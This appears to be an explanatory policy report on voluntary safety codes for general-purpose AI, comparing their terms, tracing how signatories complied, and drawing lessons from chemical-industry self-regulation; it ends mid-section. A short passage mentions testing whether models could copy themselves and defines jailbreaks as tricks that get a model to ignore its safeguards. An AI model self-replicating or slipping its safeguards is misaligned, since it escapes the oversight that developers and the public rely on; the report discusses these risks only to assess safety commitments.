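# Voluntary codes for general-purpose AI models: why their effect has been limited and how monitoring could strengthen them

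## What voluntary codes for general-purpose AI are and how they differ

A voluntary code for general-purpose AI is a set of commitments about how to build, test and release powerful AI models, which companies can choose to sign. Governments have brokered most of these codes. The first prominent one dates from July 2023, when seven American companies made promises to the Biden administration. At least six more have followed, the latest in November 2026. Signatories have promised to test their models for dangerous abilities and to protect them from theft, and some have promised to abandon a model if they cannot make it safe enough. The codes overlap a good deal in what companies promise, and differ much more in whether anyone checks compliance and what happens to a company that breaks a promise.

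### The basic terms, and one commitment up close

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks and be built into many products. The best-known examples are the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The EU AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, uses the term "provider" for whoever develops such a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market. The legal publisher Chambers notes that this includes public authorities and individuals as well as firms. OpenAI is a provider, but a bank that only uses an OpenAI model to run its customer service is not.

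The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies agreed, among other things, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. The full text is in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents, under *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

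Suppose a signatory worries that its next model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. It first writes down a threshold, meaning a level of risk it would consider intolerable without safeguards, and explains how it chose that level. It tests the model before release, and where appropriate during training, to see how close the model comes to the threshold. If the model crosses it, the company adds safeguards, such as changing the model's behaviour or securing the files that contain it, and estimates the remaining risk. If that risk is still too high, the company has to hold the model back. The signatories also agreed to set this out in a safety framework, a published policy on how a company tests for severe risks and what it will do at stated risk levels. Each had to publish one by the next summit, in France in February 2025.

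That is a substantial promise, but the company both sets the thresholds and judges whether the model has crossed them. Its home government has a say in the thresholds only "as appropriate". The text requires that people inside or outside the company be able to tell when a model breaches a threshold, but nobody is responsible for checking, and signatories need only explain how, "if at all", outside parties help to assess their adherence. A company that releases a model despite a breach faces no penalty.

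Some agreements made at AI summits are not codes in this sense. After the New Delhi summit of February 2026, 86 countries and two international organisations signed a declaration with no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). MeriTalk reported that the text stresses the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", but governments signed it, and it contains no commitment that a company could break.

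### Seven codes, July 2023 to November 2026

In the table, "none" in the last column means that the code itself provides for no consequence.

| Code | Who signed | What they promised | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Seven US companies, then eight more in September 2023 | To test models inside and outside the company before release | Nobody | None |
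| Canada's code, September 2023 | Mostly Canadian firms, among them Cohere, BlackBerry and Telus | To assess risks, test systems and keep humans in oversight of generative AI | Nobody | None |
| G7 Hiroshima code of conduct, October 2023 | No signature list; companies take part by sending in reports | To manage risks, secure models and disclose their limits | The OECD publishes companies' own answers | None |
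| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies, later more | To publish a safety framework and hold back models above their own risk thresholds | Nobody | None |
| EU code, July 2025 | 21 companies in full, xAI in part | To document models, respect copyright and manage systemic risk | The AI Office of the European Commission | The AI Office can enforce the legal duties behind the code |
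| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX | To set up internal controls, audits and board oversight | An auditor that each company hires | None |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Nine states and nine companies | To disclose risks, build in shutdown mechanisms and share warnings | Nobody so far | None |

Several of these lists have changed since they were first announced. The first seven companies to make the White House commitments were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2023). Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability joined in September, according to a White House fact sheet reproduced by Longterm Wiki. The first sixteen organisations to make the Seoul commitments included several from outside the United States, such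 as Zhipu from China, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. The British government's page for the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that more organisations had joined by February 2025.

The Paris Call, which President Macron hosted, was still open for endorsements after the signing on 9 November, and two official lists of signatories from that week differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states and ten companies. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), from a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and drops the Japanese developer Sakana AI. The Dutch version also includes "verification" among the areas that need urgent results, while the Canadian version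 does not. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not join, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion.

Anthropic and OpenAI have signed all five codes: the two White House documents, the Seoul commitments, the EU code and the Paris Call. Meta signed the White House documents and the Seoul commitments, but declined the EU code and did not sign the Paris Call. The EU code's regulatory backing does not fully explain Meta's choices, because the Paris Call has no regulator behind it.

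### Three kinds of code

To judge whether a company has kept its word, it helps to separate voluntary codes by whether anyone outside the company sees evidence and whether they can act on it. Some codes are promises that nobody checks, some are promises with regular reporting, and some are tied to legal duties.

Most of the seven codes are promises that nobody checks. This group includes the 2023 White House commitments, Canada's code, the Seoul commitments and, for now, the Paris Call. The Seoul commitments fit less neatly because companies had a deadline for publishing safety frameworks, and anyone could see whether they had done so. But a framework only states what a company intends to do, and a single deadline is not a schedule of reports. The Paris Call has some elements of a firmer code, including a plan to publish evaluation findings in a standard format. However, it has no shared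 risk limits, and Stanciuc's report cites the French safety group CeSIA's verdict that it lacks teeth.

The G7's Hiroshima code is the clearest example of a voluntary code with regular reporting. The G7 governments issued it in October 2023 and did not ask companies to sign it. Since 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, has run a questionnaire based on the code and published the answers. Outsiders can now compare what companies say about the same practice and see which companies have not responded. But the companies write their own answers, and the OECD does not audit them.

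The White House Accord is the hardest to classify because it includes an independent audit, but the company hires the auditor and the reports go to the company's own directors. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control that the signatories agreed to: controls on the models themselves, an internal team that tests those controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that hears from all of them. President Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but for now the accord creates no regulatory requirement.

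On 3 December 2026, the administration's AI task force and the companies set deadlines for four of the accord's goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), which quotes the news site Semafor. Each company is to have an external auditor by the end of the month. Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January, as Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). Faisal notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (2026) that a company faces no penalty for missing a date. Until the auditors' findings reach someone outside the companies, the accord probably belongs with the promises that nobody checks. If the findings do reach outsiders, it could become a reporting code fairly quickly.

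### The EU code: a voluntary route to binding duties

Only the EU code is tied to legal duties. Signing it is voluntary, but all providers covered by the underlying law must obey that law whether or not they sign.

The duties are in two articles of the AI Act. Article 53 requires all providers of general-purpose models to document the model, inform the businesses that build on it, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content, with some exemptions for open-source models. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to also evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. In the Act, systemic risk means a large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models.

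According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the code's chapters follow the same division. The Transparency and Copyright chapters correspond to Article 53, and the Safety and Security chapter to Article 55. Thirteen independent experts wrote the code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the Portuguese trade agency's site Portugal Global. The Commission and the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, then confirmed that the code was an adequate way to show compliance.

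A provider that signs and follows the code can therefore point to it as evidence that it meets its duties, while a provider that does not sign has the same duties but must produce other evidence. In its answers to providers' questions, the European Commission says it expects non-signers to report their measures to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them, and to explain why those measures are enough, for example through a gap analysis that compares them with the measures in the code. Non-signers may also get more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about what they do. For signatories, the Commission concentrates on whether they follow the code.

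Companies have the same underlying duties whether or not they sign the EU code, but signing has advantages. Bertuzzi reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025) that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The article also reported that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign when the first signatures came in. "Forcing" seems too strong, because companies that refuse mostly face extra paperwork and uncertainty.

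Signing the code binds a provider fairly loosely. The European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) says that providers that sign "signal their intent to adhere". A provider may opt out of a chapter, but it then loses the easier route to compliance for the duties that chapter covers. It may also withdraw from the code at any time. The AI Office is to review the code at least every two years, and signatories decide again whether to sign an updated text. The AI Office also said at the outset that it would not necessarily treat a company as in breach for failing to carry out every measure immediately after signing, and that it would assume good faith and help.

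None of that relaxes the legal duties, which have applied since 2 August 2025. A company that withdrew from the code would have the same duties and would need new evidence that it met them. The AI Office gained the power to enforce the duties in August 2026 for new models, and gains it in August 2027 for models that were already on the market.

### Who has signed the EU code

The European Commission's latest list has 21 full signatories. They include Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft, as well as the model developers OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral AI, Cohere, Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs. The other eleven are ServiceNow, WRITER, Fastweb, Almawave, Domyn, LINAGORA, Pleias, Bria AI, Dweve, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta. The total was higher at the start, when some 26 companies had signed as of 1 August 2025, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*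 (2025). An older copy of the list includes Accexible, which is not on the current one, and some current signatories may have joined later.

Which companies have signed matters more than how many, because the Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. Many of the 21 signatories are small firms that will probably never build such a model. For the gravest risks, what matters is that companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed and that some of their competitors have not. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, three of China's main developers, are among those that have not signed.

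xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed the Safety and Security chapter alone. It has to show by other adequate means that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright.

Meta refused the whole code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went further than the Act. Meta must still comply with Article 53, and with Article 55 for any model with systemic risk that it places on the European market. It has to show the AI Office by its own means that it complies with every duty, while xAI has to do so on two subjects and Google on none.

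## What companies did after they signed

Outsiders can check what signatories did under two of the seven codes. Four researchers scored the signatories of the 2023 White House commitments on each promise, and several groups have tracked which Seoul signatories published the safety framework they had promised. The largest American developers did fairly well in both assessments. Many of the other signatories did about half of what they had promised or less, at least as far as the public can see. It is much harder to tell how much of the good conduct resulted from the codes.

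### Scoring the White House commitments

The White House document lists eight commitments in three pages but does not define what would count as keeping them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) therefore splits them into 30 indicators, which are narrow yes-or-no questions based on the document's wording. For example, the commitment on societal risks became four questions about whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances AI safety research, takes steps to advance privacy, and takes steps to protect children.

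The researchers answered the 30 questions for each of 16 companies, making 480 judgements in all. Fifteen of the companies had signed in 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. The researchers used only what the companies had disclosed by 31 December 2024, such as technical reports, blog posts and product policies, and ignored leaks and press coverage. Where a question concerned a particular model, they assessed the company's flagship model. Two researchers scored every item separately, supporting each score with a source and a quotation, and agreed on 363 of the 480. The whole team settled the rest through discussion.

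Companies satisfied about 53% of the indicators on average (52% in the publisher's abstract, 53.3% in the results section of the proceedings paper by Wang and colleagues). OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). IBM scored 53%, most of the others scored between 37% and 50%, and Apple came last with 13%.

The averages also vary widely between commitments. In the table below, red-teaming means deliberately attacking a model to find out what harm it can do. Model weights are the files of numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model.

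| Commitment | Indicators | Average score | Companies at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarks and other proof of origin for audio and images | 4 | 92% | 1 |
| Public reporting on capabilities, limits and risks | 7 | 64% | 0 |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% | 0 |
| Sharing information with companies and governments | 4 | 53% | 0 |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% | 6 |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% | 5 |
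| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% | 8 |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% | 11 |

Weight security had three indicators: keeping the weights in a secure environment, running a programme to detect insider threats, and limiting access to staff who need it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft showed two of the three, Amazon and Google showed one, and the other eleven companies showed none. The 17% average treats Palantir's score as zero, but the researchers gave it full marks by default in their detailed grid because, to their knowledge, it does not develop frontier models. With full marks for Palantir, the average is 23% and ten companies have zero. Either way, no company that develops frontier models showed all three protections.

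The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, while the eight that signed in September averaged 44.6%. Two extra months can hardly explain a gap that large, since both groups had more than 15 months before the scoring. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's business better.

### Reading the zeros and the ones

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public document good enough to show that a company had kept that part of its promise, though it may have done so. Salesforce, for example, scored zero on internal red-teaming despite holding 19 exercises, because nothing it published showed that they covered misuse, societal risks and national security. A company may also have good reasons not to discuss its security, since a full description of how it guards its model weights would help someone steal them. Apart from the commitment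 on public reporting, no company had promised to publish anything.

A zero for public reporting therefore comes closest to indicating a broken promise. All 16 companies described what their models can do, which also helps to market them, but only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) reported safety evaluations of their flagship model. Even here, a zero is open to dispute. The text that the July 2023 group signed covered only models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, and the researchers scored Microsoft on Phi-4, a small model that probably fell outside it.

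Scores of one also need careful reading, because some were given by default. Companies whose flagship produced no audio or images automatically received all four watermarking points. Half of Palantir's 14 points in the detailed grid were defaults of this kind. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) repeats the finding that companies did best on watermarking and similar measures, but does not mention the defaults. The ranking still holds, because the companies that do make audio or images averaged 84%.

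The researchers were also lenient where the wording was vague. They gave Meta the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse material. They also gave Google, Microsoft and Meta the point for including AI systems in their bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, a review from the first anniversary, cites the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, who found that these three programmes left out jailbreaks, tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Stein-Perlman thought most companies were technically meeting most commitments, often weakly.

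That review also found that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, although the White House text lists this risk. Meta replied that it tests for autonomous cyber capabilities, which could be considered a precursor to self-copying. This answer is reasonable but partial, because the commitment lists both risks. In the later study, only Anthropic and OpenAI received the point for red-teaming that covered every listed risk.

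Wang and colleagues make three recommendations for the next code. Commitments should state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company has reached it. They should fit each company's role, so that a firm that builds no models isn't asked to promise to protect model weights. The public should also be able to verify that companies have kept their commitments. For example, six months after signing, each company could publish a report on what it did to meet each one.

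The last recommendation seems the most urgent, because the companies' own accounts were a poor substitute. Meta claimed that publishing material about its models met the commitment on information sharing, but the researchers were looking for information shared beyond what is already public. Salesforce claimed credit for a bug bounty without saying whether the program covered its AI systems. Anthropic did better, with a web page that lists each of its commitments beside the actions it has taken. The researchers praised the format but noted that such a page does not prove that the actions meet any standard.

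There is much less evidence on how companies have followed Canada's code, which has no appointed checker. Wang and colleagues describe the code but don't score any company against it. Cohere, which signed both Canada's code and the White House commitments, scored 43% on the latter, including 71% on public reporting and zero on both weight security and bug bounties. Canada's code also asks for risk assessment and testing, so the same gaps might exist there, but one company's score on a different code is weak evidence.

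### The frameworks promised at Seoul

The Seoul commitments are easier to check in one respect, because the safety frameworks were due on a fixed date, 10 February 2025, when the French summit opened. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined the original sixteen signatories only on 7 February, three days before the deadline.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists the companies' frameworks in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Soon after the deadline, the list included frameworks from twelve of the twenty signatories. Ten were from the original sixteen: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI, whose document was still a draft. The other two were from Magic and Nvidia.

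Six signatories had published nothing of the kind: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Two more had published less than they promised. According to METR, IBM summarised its existing governance practices without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, applied a stricter test to the original sixteen. According to its press release, carried by Journal of Cyber Policy as *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), ten of them did not publicly fulfil every part of the commitment. Meta and xAI were among the ten, although both had published a document. Anthropic received the best grade, a B-, and six companies received an F. METR's list also has no framework for six of the original signatories, probably the same companies. The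 two counts differ mainly because METR recorded whether a framework existed, while the Midas Project also judged its content.

In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted the same twelve frameworks, so no company that missed the deadline had published one since. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which graded nine companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026, found that Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had still not published a framework. For the other six companies without one, METR's December 2025 count is the latest available evidence.

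The central promise was to set thresholds and hold back any model that exceeded them, but not all twelve published frameworks cover both parts. According to METR's comparison, nine contain capability thresholds, nine state conditions for halting a release, and eight contain both. A framework without capability thresholds does not necessarily breach the commitment, because the Seoul text lets companies define thresholds in other ways, such as by estimates of risk. On a fairly demanding reading, which requires both elements, eight of the twenty signatories delivered the core of what they had signed.

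Companies also have to implement the frameworks they publish. The Future of Life Institute records that Anthropic and Meta have "substantially implemented" theirs, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI are still implementing theirs. The entry for Anthropic is explicitly based on the company's answer to a survey.

### Late and missing safety reports

The White House and Seoul codes both ask companies to report publicly on their models' capabilities and limits. Companies usually do this in a model card or system card, which describes how they built and tested a model. A new model's release is a good test of how seriously a company takes this promise, because a report takes time to write and a competitor may be about to release its own model.

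Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 and presented it as its most capable model, but published no model card with it. According to a timeline by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, Google's head of product for Gemini said on 3 April that there was no card because the release was "experimental". Critics told Fortune (2025) that the omission broke promises Google had made to the US government and at Seoul. Google published a six-page card about three weeks after the release and a longer report in late June.

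In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter that accused Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust". Nolan (2025) reports in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that they objected to the delay, the thin content of the card and Google's refusal to confirm whether government bodies had tested the model. Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers had examined Gemini 2.5. However, it had told TIME that the institute received the model only after the release.

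Whether Google broke its Seoul commitments depends on the provision. The text, as archived by AGORA, calls for public reporting but sets no deadline, so publishing a model card three weeks after release did not violate it, though the card was late by common sense. Risk assessment does have to come before deployment, but companies need only consider outside testing "as appropriate", and Google could say that its internal tests were enough. It could also argue that an "experimental" model had not been deployed, even though anyone could use it for free. The lawmakers seem to have understood the problem, because they asked Google to define deployment as the moment the public gets access and to commit to a timetable for its reports.

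In 2025 OpenAI announced that it would not publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, saying the model was "not a frontier model". Nolan notes that OpenAI's reasoning models, such as o3, did better on many benchmarks. OpenAI's explanation fits the Seoul text fairly well, because the commitments apply to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and only the company decides whether a given model does. A provider with one very strong model could in principle release a series of slightly weaker ones, each far ahead of anything from two years earlier, without having to report on any of them.

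Meta published a model card for Llama 4 in 2025. It was about as short as Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro and drew similar criticism from safety researchers. Nolan reports no response from Meta.

### What the codes achieved

Before Seoul, three of the sixteen original signatories (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) had a detailed policy on severe risks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). By the deadline, twelve companies had published a framework, including firms in South Korea, Canada and the United Arab Emirates. All twelve frameworks describe safeguards for released models and some form of accountability. Eleven describe how the company will protect its model weights, the subject on which the White House study had found least. The frameworks are real progress in what companies say they will do, although Future of Life Institute reports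 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have since weakened or dropped pledges to pause.

The frameworks also gave lawmakers a starting point. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to write, publish and comply with such a framework, and signatories to the EU code are asked to set measurable tiers of risk. Several people who spoke to Transformer in 2024 valued the voluntary commitments as prototypes that governments could observe in practice before legislating.

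Outside testing also became more common, after a slow start. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four major developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given the UK AI Safety Institute this access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Later that year, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. Six large developers also share information on risks through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that has published technical reports on putting safety frameworks into practice.

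The G7's questionnaire has had a more mixed response. The Future of Life Institute found substantive submissions from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but none from Meta, xAI or Mistral, which are all headquartered in G7 countries.

The codes also give critics a text to quote. The British lawmakers could accuse Google of a breach because it had signed one. Without it, they could only have complained in general terms that the company should be more open, and Google would have had less reason to answer.

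### Would the companies have done it anyway?

Companies may have promised only what they were already doing, so it is hard to credit the codes with the conduct that followed. The White House study cannot settle the matter because its scores do not depend on when a practice began. The researchers searched for actions since the start of 2023, half a year before the first signatures. Salesforce got its point for protecting children through its role in a task force, and the source for that point dates from 2019. Even the Frontier Model Forum is not clearly a result of the commitments. The White House text asked companies to establish or join such a forum, and four of them founded this one in the same month, but they may already have been planning it.

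The gap between early and late signatories probably reflects differences between the companies more than any effect of signing early. Six of the seven early signatories belong to the Frontier Model Forum, and those six had the six highest scores. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, below the average of the companies that signed two months later. If signing early had improved conduct, Inflection would probably have scored higher, though a single company is weak evidence.

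There is better evidence for the effect of the Seoul commitments, based on when companies published their frameworks. Three of the twelve frameworks existed before the summit, so Seoul can account for nine at most. But more than half of all such frameworks were new in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, and METR's list already had all twelve soon after the February deadline. It is unlikely that so many companies independently chose those weeks, so the deadline very likely influenced when they published. Even without it, some of them might have published later, for instance to prepare for the EU's legal duties, which began to apply that August.

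Comparing signatories with companies that never signed gives only weak evidence of what signing did, because the available group is small and lopsided. Of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index, seven signed at Seoul, and five of those have a framework. The two that did not sign, DeepSeek and Alibaba, have none. This difference may reflect where the companies are based rather than whether they signed. Both non-signatories are Chinese, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out that none of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework either. Among Chinese developers, then, signing made no visible difference. All the American and European companies in the index signed, so it includes no non-signatories from those regions for comparison.

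Better evidence would have to come from inside the companies. If a signatory set up a programme to detect insider threats in October 2023, three months after making its promise to the White House, the public would see only the date and might take it as compliance. A budget request from that spring would show that the programme would have gone ahead anyway, whereas a memo citing the commitment as the reason for new spending would suggest that the promise had an effect. Decisions that disadvantaged the company would be stronger evidence still, such as postponing a release because the safety report was not ready. Google instead released Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing its report, and OpenAI decided that GPT-4.1 did not require one.

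The six-month report that Wang and colleagues propose is meant partly to make clear what companies changed because of their commitments. Companies would have an obvious incentive to make the code and themselves look good. A record made at the time of signing would be harder to distort. Whoever runs the code could ask each company, before it signs, which of the promised practices it already has and since when. This would take very little effort, and without it even a careful study two years later would have no baseline.

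## Why unchecked promises fall short, and what monitoring changed in other industries

The AI codes are too recent, and their signatories' earlier practices too poorly recorded, to show how much difference monitoring would make. Other industries have used voluntary codes for much longer, and the promises made by American chemical firms, European carmakers and social media companies were later measured, in some cases for more than a decade. Their experience suggests that monitoring helps under fairly narrow conditions. It does little when a company loses nothing by being caught breaking a promise, and it can mislead when it measures the wrong thing.

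### Why companies break promises that nobody checks

Keeping a promise usually costs money, and a company cannot be sure that its rivals are spending the same. An AI developer must pay for staff and security, but it may lose more from delay, since holding a model back a month for tests gives competitors an extra month to win its customers. Meanwhile, everyone benefits from its caution. Lenox (2004) points out in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that a failure to self-regulate often hurts the whole industry. If one developer's model caused a disaster, every developer would face the new laws that followed. Each therefore has a reason to free ride, benefiting from the others' caution while skimping on its own.

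Outsiders also see very little of what companies do. Hardly anyone outside a company can check whether its engineers follow the safety framework it has published. King and Lenox's study of the American chemical industry, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, describes two consequences. Poor performers may join a code to hide among better companies (adverse selection), and members may adopt its outward form without making the effort (moral hazard).

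A company gets much of the credit for a code on the day it signs, before it has changed anything. Some evidence from the chemical industry suggests that this credit is worth having. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that the harm one company's accident did to other companies grew after a major industry crisis, then shrank once the industry had set up a joint programme. King and Lenox suspect that a shared code can act as a "smoke screen", because outsiders find it harder to tell careful companies from careless ones when all have signed the same text.

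Most of the AI codes also set no penalty for a breach. Journalists and lawmakers can complain, as they did about Google's late model card, but a company cannot know in advance whether a complaint will have consequences, and often there are none.

Finally, a company can leave a code or rewrite its promises, since it writes its own safety framework. Several leading developers have already weakened or dropped pledges to pause. Companies are most tempted to do this when a promise starts to matter, for instance when a model has crossed a threshold and a rival is about to release a similar one. Companies do need some freedom to correct a threshold they chose badly, but outsiders can't always tell whether a company is correcting a mistake or backing away from its promise.

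### When compliance pays

Much of this comes down to one inequality. A company that weighs only costs keeps a promise when

C < p × L

where C is the cost of compliance, p is the chance that someone detects a breach, and L is what the company loses if that happens. The loss might be a fine, but it could also be a cancelled contract or a lawsuit.

Suppose that a company has promised to secure its model weights. The numbers in the table are invented.

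| Cost of compliance | Chance of detection | Loss if detected | Expected loss from a breach | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 5% | $50 million | $2.5 million | Break the promise |
| $10 million | 50% | $50 million | $25 million | Keep it |
| $10 million | 100% | $0.1 million | $0.1 million | Break it |
| $2 million | 5% | $50 million | $2.5 million | Keep it |

With a 5% chance of detection, the company saves $7.5 million on average by breaking its promise, but with a 50% chance, keeping the promise is $15 million cheaper on average. The two choices cost the same on average at 20%, which is the cost of compliance divided by the loss from being caught.

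In the third row, the only consequence of a breach is a week of bad press, which costs the company $100,000. That loss is too small to make compliance worthwhile even if an inspector catches every breach, because monitoring raises the chance of detection but not the size of the loss. A code would therefore fail with this company if it had excellent monitoring but no consequences, or a huge fine for breaches that nobody could find.

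For the last row, suppose $8 million of the original cost is sales the company would lose to less careful competitors while it did the work. If monitoring convinces the company that its competitors are doing the same work, its cost falls to $2 million, and even a 5% chance of detection is enough. Monitoring can therefore change a company's decision by showing what other companies are doing, which is a good reason to publish results by name.

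There is some evidence that companies behave this way. *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards* (Christmann and Taylor, 2005) examined firms in China that held certificates for international management standards. How fully a firm complied depended on how closely its customers monitored it and what sanctions it expected from them, as well as on what the customers wanted and what the firm was able to do.

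The inequality leaves out several influences on compliance. Some managers mean what they sign, and some employees will protest or resign if the company goes back on its word. King and Lenox list other ways a code without penalties might work: executives may be embarrassed to lag behind their peers, companies may come to see the promised conduct as normal, and they may learn useful methods from each other. A company may also want to comply but lack the skill. Companies rarely face a simple choice between keeping a promise and breaking it, because they can comply in part or spend their money on looking compliant.

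### Responsible Care: more than a decade without outside checks

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. King and Lenox cite polls in which the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the American chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's main trade body, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded in the late 1980s with a programme called Responsible Care.

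Every member of the trade body had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. Most of these concerned how a company organised its work, and the codes set no limit on pollution. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount. A company could satisfy it by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and the chief executive signed the result. One of the trade body's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The trade body could expel a company that persistently ignored the programme, but it had not expelled anyone by the time King and Lenox wrote, about a decade after the start.

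King and Lenox could test the programme because the US Environmental Protection Agency had collected reports of toxic releases from individual factories since 1987, whether or not their owners belonged to the programme. They followed 3,606 factories from 1987 to 1996, weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, and compared each factory with others of similar size in the same line of business.

Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to belong to the programme, which fits the worry about adverse selection. Members improved no faster than non-members. In some statistical models they improved more slowly, but that difference was no longer significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies or facilities. The safer conclusion is that the programme had no visible benefit for emissions, rather than that it did harm.

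The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the ten years. Because non-members also cut theirs, the code deserves little credit for the fall in members' pollution after they signed, though someone who looked only at members might well have credited it. Perhaps it deserves some, because non-members' cuts sped up after 1990, and King and Lenox think the programme may have drawn public attention to those companies.

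The evidence on accidents is more favourable. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001. Companies that join a programme may differ from the rest in ways that also affect their safety, so the researchers used differences in pollution-related regulatory pressure, which made some companies more likely to join but should not have affected accidents directly. They estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a fall of 69.3%. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate shrank to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. That is still a worthwhile reduction, but the 69.3% figure should be treated with caution because the two methods gave such different results.

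Accident prevention is also where a company has the strongest reasons of its own to improve. An explosion destroys the owner's plant and injures its workers, whereas people elsewhere bear much of the harm from routine pollution. A code with no penalties may well work better for preventing explosions than for reducing emissions.

### What happened when auditors arrived

In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group tested whether members kept to Responsible Care by telephoning 192 facilities and asking nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. According to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014), 58% responded, and 17% of those, about 19 facilities, answered every question. The trade body introduced reviews by industry peers in 1996. When the group repeated the survey in 1998, only a quarter of the facilities were willing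 and able to share the required information.

In 2002 the trade body approved a much stronger check, which required every member to obtain certification from an independent third party starting in 2005. Members had to complete the first round by the end of 2007 and renew every three years. The change gave researchers a good test of monitoring, because they could compare members with non-members before and after it.

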